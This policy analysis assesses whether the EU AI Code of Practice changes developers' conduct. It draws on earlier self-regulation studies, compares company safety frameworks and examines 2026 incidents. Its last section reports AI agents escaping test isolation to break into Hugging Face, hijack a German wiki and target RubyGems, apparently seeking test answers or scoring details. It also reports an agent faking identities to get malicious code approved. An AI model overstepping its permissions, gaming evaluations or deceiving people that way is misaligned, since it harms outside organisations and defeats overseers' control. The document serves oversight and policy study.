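| AI Code, safety chapter | Fines under the Act, none for leaving the Code | AI Office can request documents and test models | 5 to 15 companies expected | Poorly: catastrophes are rare |
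| US meat and poultry rules | Penalties under federal law | Inspectors on site | About 5,000 plants | Well: laboratories can test meat |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in practice | No compulsory outside check | More than 100 companies | Well: plants report toxic releases |
| US environmental self-policing | Ordinary penalties, reduced for companies that report themselves | Government inspectors | Thousands of plants | Fairly well: inspectors can find violations |
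| EU disinformation code | None until July 2025, then fines under EU law | Companies' own reports, then yearly audits | 34 signatories in 2022 | Poorly: people disagree on what counts |

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. According to Nash, American trade associations have tended to impose environmental codes in industries that the public and the government distrust. AI developers also had reason to reassure governments before the Code existed.

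When the public blames the whole industry for one company's failure, every company wants the others to behave well. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three resulting problems: heavy polluters may join mainly to improve their image (adverse selection), members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard), and companies outside may benefit from the better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of the scheme, had already identified such collective action problems.

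The best-known test is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), which compared members of the program with non-members, using the toxic releases that more than 3,000 American plants reported between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

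The comparison group was essential because the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A study of members alone would have found that pollution fell after they joined, and might have credited the scheme.

An industry representative responded to the study by telling the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. Citing a government report, King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the research had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". He also observes that programmes that work usually rely on outside pressure, impartial evaluation and often third-party checks.

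The AI Code has stronger sanctions behind it than Responsible Care did, because a signatory that does nothing is still subject to the Act. But its effect on conduct is harder to measure. Responsible Care's failure was visible because plants reported their emissions every year, whether or not they were members. Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on the Code's signatories, because there are too few of them and there is no comparable yearly figure for systemic risk.

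### Environmental self-policing

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises backed by an active regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which plants improved their compliance after promising to police themselves.

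Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked less well at the plants where the regulator most needed it.

One result favours close supervision and the other favours leaving companies alone. Both can hold if inspections push all companies to keep their commitments, while a direct threat mainly draws in companies that want to avoid trouble. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also care more about complying. Short and Toffel could not randomly assign companies to volunteer, so their data can't fully separate the effect of the promise from existing differences between companies that made it and those that didn't.

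Signatories of the AI Code are somewhere in between. In July 2025 they faced a law but no immediate fines, and no regulator had threatened any of them individually. On Short and Toffel's evidence, this is a fairly good start if close supervision follows. The comparison has limits, because factory inspectors know roughly what a violation looks like, while experts still disagree about how to test a frontier model.

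### The EU's disinformation code

The closest parallel to the AI Code is the EU's code on disinformation, which large online platforms first signed in 2018. Two years later, the Commission complained that the platforms applied the code inconsistently and that the code lacked indicators to measure progress. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures.

Twitter, now X, left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code had no penalty for leaving, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to bind the largest platforms that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined X EUR 120 million under the DSA for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers' access. The code also had commitments on advertising transparency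 and access for researchers. Leaving it freed X from those commitments but not from its legal duties on the same subjects. A developer that withdrew from the AI Code would likewise still have its duties under the AI Act.

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. Large platforms can now use it to help show that they manage the risks covered by the law, which gives it a legal function close to that of the AI Code. Unlike the AI Code, it also now has a yearly audit, in which independent auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments.

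Some companies reacted by promising less. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would drop its fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. It could do this because the disinformation code let companies choose which measures to accept. Companies have less freedom to do the same under the AI Code, because they sign whole chapters. But they can still press for weaker wording when the AI Office reviews the text, and they will have more reason to do so if the Office enforces the current version strictly.

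It is hard to say whether the disinformation code reduced disinformation. In September 2023 TrustLab, a company that monitors online content, published a pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which found the highest share of disinformation on X. The study had no comparable figures from before X left the code, so it couldn't show whether leaving had made any difference. Anyone measuring the AI Code's effect will also lack comparable earlier figures, because before July 2025 developers ran different tests on their models and reported the results differently.

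## What have signatories written to show that they follow the Code?

Most of the leading signatories have published policies on severe AI risks, and OpenAI has published one specifically for the Code. But signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, so a public document that is late or lacks detail doesn't prove a breach. It can still show how a company interprets the commitments and whether the company wrote anything new because of the Code.

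### What companies had written before the Code

AI developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025. Seven of them have signed at least the Code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

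In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared five developers' policies with the Code's governance measures. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies were older than the Code, so they show what the two companies had put in writing without it. Meta hasn't signed the Code, but is a useful comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of policy | May 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
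| Who decides on release | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils approve response plans | Unnamed leadership team | Not defined |
| Who oversees the process | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee, which can reverse decisions | Internal councils | Unclear | Nobody named |
| Audits | Of security | Of security, by third parties | Only as an example of a safeguard | None | None |
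| How staff can raise concerns | Anonymous channels, including to the board | Reports that the company tracks and investigates | Not covered | Not covered | To government agencies, about imminent threats |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of its safety policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect some of its directors. The Institute took the names of Google's councils from an earlier version of Google's policy.

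Anthropic and OpenAI already had written rules for testing a model, deciding on its release and informing the board, so the Code required little new of them on those points. It required more on audits, because their existing audits covered security, while Measure 8.1 requires someone to check the whole process for managing systemic risk.

Reporting to a regulator was also a bigger change for some companies than for others. The Institute found no written requirement at OpenAI to notify any outside body if a model tested above the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind intended to share information with governments once a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on every model with systemic risk, regardless of test results.

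Security is probably where the Code went furthest beyond the published policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' safeguards in *Indicator Risk Treatment* and found that Google had declined to list specific controls for each security level because it expected them to change substantially. OpenAI gave only illustrative examples. Anthropic described its requirements as high-level outcomes, and in May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its security standard had to withstand. Two months later, the Code required signatories to implement a list of controls and to plan for insiders. It's not obvious that a company may leave out the most capable insiders.

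A policy can address a subject without committing the company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' policies and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

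By these scores, about half of what the assessors looked for existed somewhere in the industry, but the typical company had less than a fifth of it. A code that only collected the best existing practices could therefore still have required a lot from each signatory. This is a reason for some caution about the companies' claim that they were already doing most of what the Code requires, although the scores don't measure adherence to the Code.

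### One document for safety, another for the law

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nearly ten months after the systemic-risk duties began to apply. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had applied "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework, the older voluntary policy, to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* is the safety framework it must publish as a large developer under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). For the Code, it is also the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. The full version is a separate document, so the summary may leave out commitments that OpenAI has made to the AI Office.

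Anthropic had made a similar split five months earlier, when it announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement did not mention the Code. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

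Anthropic now seems more likely to be using its compliance framework for the Code than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When it decided to sign in July 2025, it presented the Code's Frameworks as building on the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, it described the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation to that list (Anthropic, 2026). Manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must analyse, and the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy don't cover it. Anthropic presumably added it because of the Code, although it hasn't explained the change.

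OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents differ from their voluntary policies in more than length. The table compares the risks in the two compliance documents with the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy, as of July 2026.

| Risk | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Covered | No threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers | Covered | Two thresholds |
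| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Still under study | Covered | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | Covered | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Covered, together with sabotage | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| AI that automates research | Part of loss of control | Not listed separately | Threshold |

Anthropic's compliance framework includes more kinds of risk, but its voluntary policy gives more attention to AI that automates research, which Anthropic considers especially dangerous. So the law seems to have broadened what Anthropic assesses, or at least what it writes down. (Anthropic also studies cybersecurity and other risks outside both documents.)

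### How much OpenAI commits itself to

OpenAI defines its tiers by what a model can recognisably do. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Tier 2 if it removes the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can help a novice create a known threat, and Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one or carry out the entire process without people.

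The public text gives no test score that separates one tier from the next. OpenAI sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but then makes "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. That is sensible, since a single score can mislead. It also means that nobody outside the company can predict a model's tier, even with the test results.

Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This argument is reasonable, because an influence operation depends heavily on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a test before release can hardly reproduce. But Measure 4.1 makes no exception for risks that are hard to measure. If the full Framework also lacks tiers for harmful manipulation, OpenAI hasn't carried out this measure.

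OpenAI is more convincing on safety margins. It treats the result of one round of testing as the least a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This approach doesn't specify a percentage, but it would have required Company L, the hypothetical developer whose test could not rule out a score of 66% against a threshold of 60%, to add safeguards.

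If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It does not say it would stop developing the model, although Measure 4.2 covers development too. OpenAI also says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluation unless the company qualifies for an exception.

OpenAI's text on security follows the Code closely and groups most of its controls under the Code's four headings: protection of unreleased weights, hardening of access to them, insider threats and security assurance. OpenAI encrypts its weights, requires several people to approve access, and restricts a running model's outbound connections. But in the public text, OpenAI doesn't name the attackers that these controls are meant to keep out, which is the subject of Measure 6.1. OpenAI may have withheld details to avoid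 helping attackers, though naming a type of attacker would reveal little.

The full Framework could fill all of these gaps. If it does, the only remaining criticism is that the public summary is weaker than what OpenAI told its regulator, which would be odd, since the company wants credit for its safety work.

### Does the split keep compliance away from real decisions?

A suspicious reader could see the two documents as a way to keep the regulator busy, with lawyers maintaining the compliance framework while executives make decisions about models under a separate policy that they can change when they like. The more charitable view is that a legal document has to cover everything the law lists, including risks the company considers minor, while a separate policy can stay short and go further. Anthropic gives the second explanation, saying that it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus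 on its most central measures and not to "address every obligation we face".

OpenAI's text contains some evidence for the suspicion. The company's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework and decides which ones are necessary to keep it state-of-the-art. It is strange to give that decision mainly to lawyers, since it depends on what the best testers and security engineers are doing. However, the heads of safety, preparedness and security may propose updates.

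OpenAI has also assigned the EU duties to OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of its models in the EU, whose board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". For how it decides on deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership approves or rejects. So OpenAI appears to make the deployment decision under its voluntary policy, and the compliance framework describes that process. This would be a problem if the voluntary process were less strict than the Code, because the public text doesn't explain whether the Irish board could stop a release that the parent company wanted.

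A yearly check could reveal such a divergence. OpenAI will assess its framework at least every 12 months, and if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the Code, it will write a plan to fix the problem. Anthropic did something similar under its own policy before the Code existed. In October 2024, it reported finishing a round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

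Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, a shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The extension also looks like a company loosening a rule it had just broken. An honest self-assessment under the Code could lead to the same kind of change, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to welcome it.

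### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

Anthropic's policy changed much more in February 2026. Until then, the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, ended this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to the recommendations unilaterally because the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

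Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay a model. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe, until it matches them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

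Anthropic has already made that threshold harder to reach. Under the April wording, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model could cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help. For example, if the pace would otherwise have halved and AI tools kept it at its former level, that would have counted as a doubling under the April wording but no longer does. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace doesn't qualify. This is reasonable, but the change also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic has promised to delay.

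Not every revision weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic issues these public assessments every three to six months. It also clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, though every company has that freedom.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI policy blogger thezvi concluded that the policy depends on trust. Anthropic can change it at any time, and he found nothing in it likely to bind the company in an important way. He still expects it to have some influence, mainly because Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

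Anthropic probably didn't break the Code by dropping the pledge, because the pledge was voluntary and the Code doesn't require a company to keep its other policies unchanged. But the Code bans going ahead with an unacceptable risk, regardless of what competitors do. As long as Anthropic adheres to the Code, it is therefore still committed to something close to what it gave up in February, at least for the risks that the Code covers.

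This could lead to a conflict. Anthropic might find a serious risk of biological attacks in a new model when two competitors already sell equally dangerous ones. Under its voluntary policy, it would weigh the risks against the benefits and might argue that its own model adds little to the danger. If that argument played a major role, the board and the Trust would have to approve the decision, and Anthropic would have to publish what it knows about its competitors and what it did to warn the public. It could then release the model.

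The Code would first require Anthropic to determine that the risk is acceptable by the criteria in its Framework. If those criteria cover only the model itself, they would block the release, and the compliance document would have mattered more than the voluntary one. If they allow the same argument about competitors, having two separate documents makes no difference, but Anthropic's argument would conflict with the AI Office's strict position on marginal risk.

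The AI Office could also check the two documents against each other. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If a public Risk Report contained such an admission and the Model Report contained a finding of acceptable risk, an official could ask the company to explain the difference.

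So the February change supports neither simple view of the split. It shows that a voluntary policy can require less than the Code as well as more, which weakens the claim that companies keep such policies separate in order to go further. It also shows why a compliance document may be worth having. In December 2025, Anthropic praised California's law because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic gave up a more important promise because of competition, though it did so openly.

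Anthropic's policy also calls for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A good result would therefore be the same limited kind of evidence as adherence to the Code.

### Google, xAI and the rest

Google published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, two months after the Code. It regularly tests its models against "alert thresholds", which it sets below the critical levels so that it has time to react. The Future of Life Institute reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is a small but useful example of a written threshold leading to action before anything went wrong. The Code probably did not prompt this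 response, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market when the Code came out.

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, also after the Code. It was the weakest of the signatories' policies in the November comparison. The company didn't explain how it decides on a release, and argued that the expected benefits of a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Measure 4.2 asks whether the risk is acceptable, so xAI would have to show how the benefits enter into that judgement.

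xAI's safeguards were more concrete. For Grok 4, it used filters aimed narrowly at biological and chemical weapons. But the Institute found that the framework's safeguards did not correspond to its thresholds, so a reader couldn't tell what xAI would do differently if a model became more dangerous. The document was thin for a company that signed only the safety chapter, citing safety as its reason, though xAI may have sent the AI Office a better one.

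Microsoft and Amazon had both published safety policies by December 2025. Mistral, the best-known European signatory, had agreed in Seoul to publish one but had not done so by around the same time, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page. IBM had summarised its existing governance but had not published a framework for severe risks. Neither omission shows that the company breached the Code.

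The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as deadlines in the US and EU approached. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The timing suggests that the law led companies to write more. The Code's own effect is harder to establish, because Meta refused to sign and still published a fuller framework, and California's law may explain much of what all five companies wrote. If signing had made a large difference, there should be a visible gap between Meta and the signatories. In the November comparison, Meta's policy was about as detailed as xAI's. It was clearly weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but those two companies had written theirs before they signed.

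### Do templates make the documents better?

Companies that have to write a Framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR put in the public domain. METR based the first version on a draft of the Code and revised it in August and November 2025. The November version also draws on California's law.

METR doesn't recommend copying the example as it stands, warning that it is not state-of-the-art and may not reduce risks to acceptable levels. The first point also matters legally, because Commitment 1 calls for a state-of-the-art Framework, and the Code defines that term as going "beyond best practice". If every signatory adopted the example, it would become the common practice that each is supposed to exceed.

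Parts of the template are nevertheless more precise than what OpenAI has published. In the template's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The company has to protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers before developing it, and verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber abilities before releasing it. An outsider with the test results could check whether the model had reached this tier and the company had done what it promised.

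Copying would probably help the weaker companies. If adopting all of their peers' leading practices would triple the typical score, most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The AI Office could also compare similar documents more easily and notice when one lacks a safeguard that all the others list.

A detailed policy takes work to write, so today it is some evidence that people at the company have thought about the risks. The disadvantage of a template is that the AI Office would learn less from receiving a detailed policy if anyone could produce one in an afternoon. The wording of these policies is already converging. OpenAI's definitions of cyber and weapons risks are nearly the same as METR's because both follow the Code, though OpenAI may also have used the template.

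The most informative part of a Framework may be the company's justification for when it tests its models, which METR couldn't write for it. METR's template proposes testing a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, followed by a bracketed placeholder, "Add justification for chosen trigger points." A company can copy the interval, but to justify it, the company has to know how quickly its models gain dangerous abilities between tests.

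## What do the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about signatories?

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code but still lost control of some of their models in 2026. Agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) from both companies got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI told the AI Office about the most serious known incident within days, but its record of reporting the others is unclear or worse. Both companies later paused some of their work at considerable cost. The Code didn't clearly require those pauses and probably wasn't the main reason for them.

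### How the agents got out

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. According to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk actions to find the limit of the models' abilities. It had also tried to isolate the test, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

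METR investigated the breach and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the agents were trying to obtain the solutions to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, no criminal was involved, so a company whose risk scenarios covered only malicious users would have missed this risk.

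Anthropic then searched its own records, apparently because of OpenAI's incident. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' live systems. A configuration error had left supposedly closed tests connected to the internet.

Outside researchers exposed two earlier cases at OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used a German wiki to leave results and links for one another. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents and found that some had also probed the site for security flaws. In the other case, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers allege that the agents tried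 to exploit a recently discovered flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Told the Commission, form unknown |
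| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | No formal report by mid-September |

Agents can also take unsanctioned actions when someone other than the model's provider runs the test. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July in which agents took 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. The Institute's security team contained the incident within about an hour, whereas the agents on the German wiki were active for more than seven weeks.

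### Which commitments were at stake

OpenAI was testing its models with the safeguards off when its agents attacked Hugging Face. This was roughly in line with Commitment 3, because OpenAI would have learned less about the models' full abilities with the safeguards on. But removing safeguards also makes a test more dangerous, so a company that evaluates its models more thoroughly needs better isolation than one that barely tests them.

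OpenAI is probably most exposed under Commitment 5, because the AI Office could argue that the isolation was inadequate for models chosen for their skill at cyberattacks. Commitment 6 fits less well because it is mainly about protecting the model, and here the model attacked somebody else. Commitment 2 also matters, because OpenAI's scenarios for cyberattacks and loss of control were incomplete if they did not include an agent escaping from a test.

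None of this proves that OpenAI failed to adhere to the Code, and its full risk assessment isn't public. But its agents have turned up in three places where they shouldn't have been, which makes bad luck a less plausible explanation.

### Does the Code cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes that the exemption applies to the Hugging Face case and that the duty to report incidents relates to market access. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers agree the Act does not cover testing.

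If they are right, the Act is weakest when a model may be at its most dangerous, when a developer is testing its full abilities without safeguards. There are several arguments against their reading:

- **One of the models was probably on the market.** EFE describes only the second model as pre-release, so the exemption shouldn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument has its limits, because OpenAI said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.
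- **The test didn't stay a test.** A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its testing environment and this affects the EU market, as Hardwareluxx reports. The agents attacked a real company, which is what an exemption for laboratory work presumably assumes won't happen.
- **The systemic-risk duties begin before release.** The duties to mitigate risks from development and to notify the Commission in advance about large models would make little sense if the Act ignored every model until its release.

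*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act.

The Code is clearer than the Act about models still under test. Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the European Commission counts from pre-training, so a signatory can hardly claim that the Code doesn't cover such models. But if a court accepted the research exemption, a signatory could break this commitment on an unreleased model, and there would be no legal duty for the Commission to enforce.

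The exemption has not stopped the Commission from investigating. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered this insufficient. By mid-October the Commission had not announced that either company had broken the law.

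### Was the Hugging Face breach a "serious incident"?

Article 3(49) of the Act lists the kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition also refers to AI systems, although the duty in Article 55(1)(c) falls on providers of models.

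The Hugging Face breach is a doubtful case under that list alone. Nobody was hurt, and the attack left customers' models and datasets untouched. It is unclear whether a breach that a company can repair counts as serious harm to property.

The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents in paragraph 103 of its guidelines, which settles most of the doubt about whether the breach was reportable. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's infrastructure is a natural example. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A company could still challenge the Commission's reading in court, but this would be awkward for a signatory because the Code has a deadline specifically for such breaches.

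The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The shortest deadline in the Code is two days. After the first report, the signatory sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis.

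OpenAI seems to have met the first deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack. According to its technical report, it concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

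That calculation assumes that the five days start when a company learns of its model's role. The attack had ended a week earlier, on 13 July, so OpenAI would have been late if the five days had started then. Counting from discovery is fairer, since a company can't report what it doesn't know about, but it gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that watches its agents closely.

There is good evidence that OpenAI reported the breach, but outsiders can't judge the report's quality because neither it nor any later updates are public.

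### Incidents without obvious damage

The German wiki is a harder case, partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI reported it. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, treated this as a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. As Infobae quotes him, Regnier didn't name the incident, so he may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

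The wiki activity ended on 2 July, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September, according to Reuters. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI probably missed the deadline for reporting it, even if it did eventually report it. Otherwise, no deadline applied. According to The Next Web, it's unclear when a company has to report unintended model behaviour that causes no concrete harm.

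A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, which seems likely. That reading of the Act is defensible, and OpenAI disputes what happened. But incidents that cause no damage are often the most useful to learn from, because other developers still have time to fix the same weakness.

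Official guidance hasn't closed the gap. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not the separate duty for general-purpose models. The Commission later published a reporting template for those models. Filling in the template is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a company unsure whether an incident counts loses little besides privacy by reporting it.

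In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment, meaning that models took unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The framework could fill part of the gap, but OpenAI announced it after outsiders had exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents.

Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. The Commission at least seems aware that companies might comply only on paper.

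### Pauses that no clause plainly required

OpenAI and Anthropic took several expensive steps after the summer's incidents:

- In early August, OpenAI paused internal work on its next flagship model, Astra, where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability.
- On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks. Axios reported that its largest planned training run also stayed on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.
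- On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
- In late September, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got past network restrictions during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.
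- A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Measure 4.2 of the Code, the rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk, comes closest to requiring any of this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, just as the drafters would have wanted. But because the company judges the risk itself, it could have added a safeguard, declared the risk acceptable and released the model on time, and the AI Office would have struggled to prove that this was wrong.

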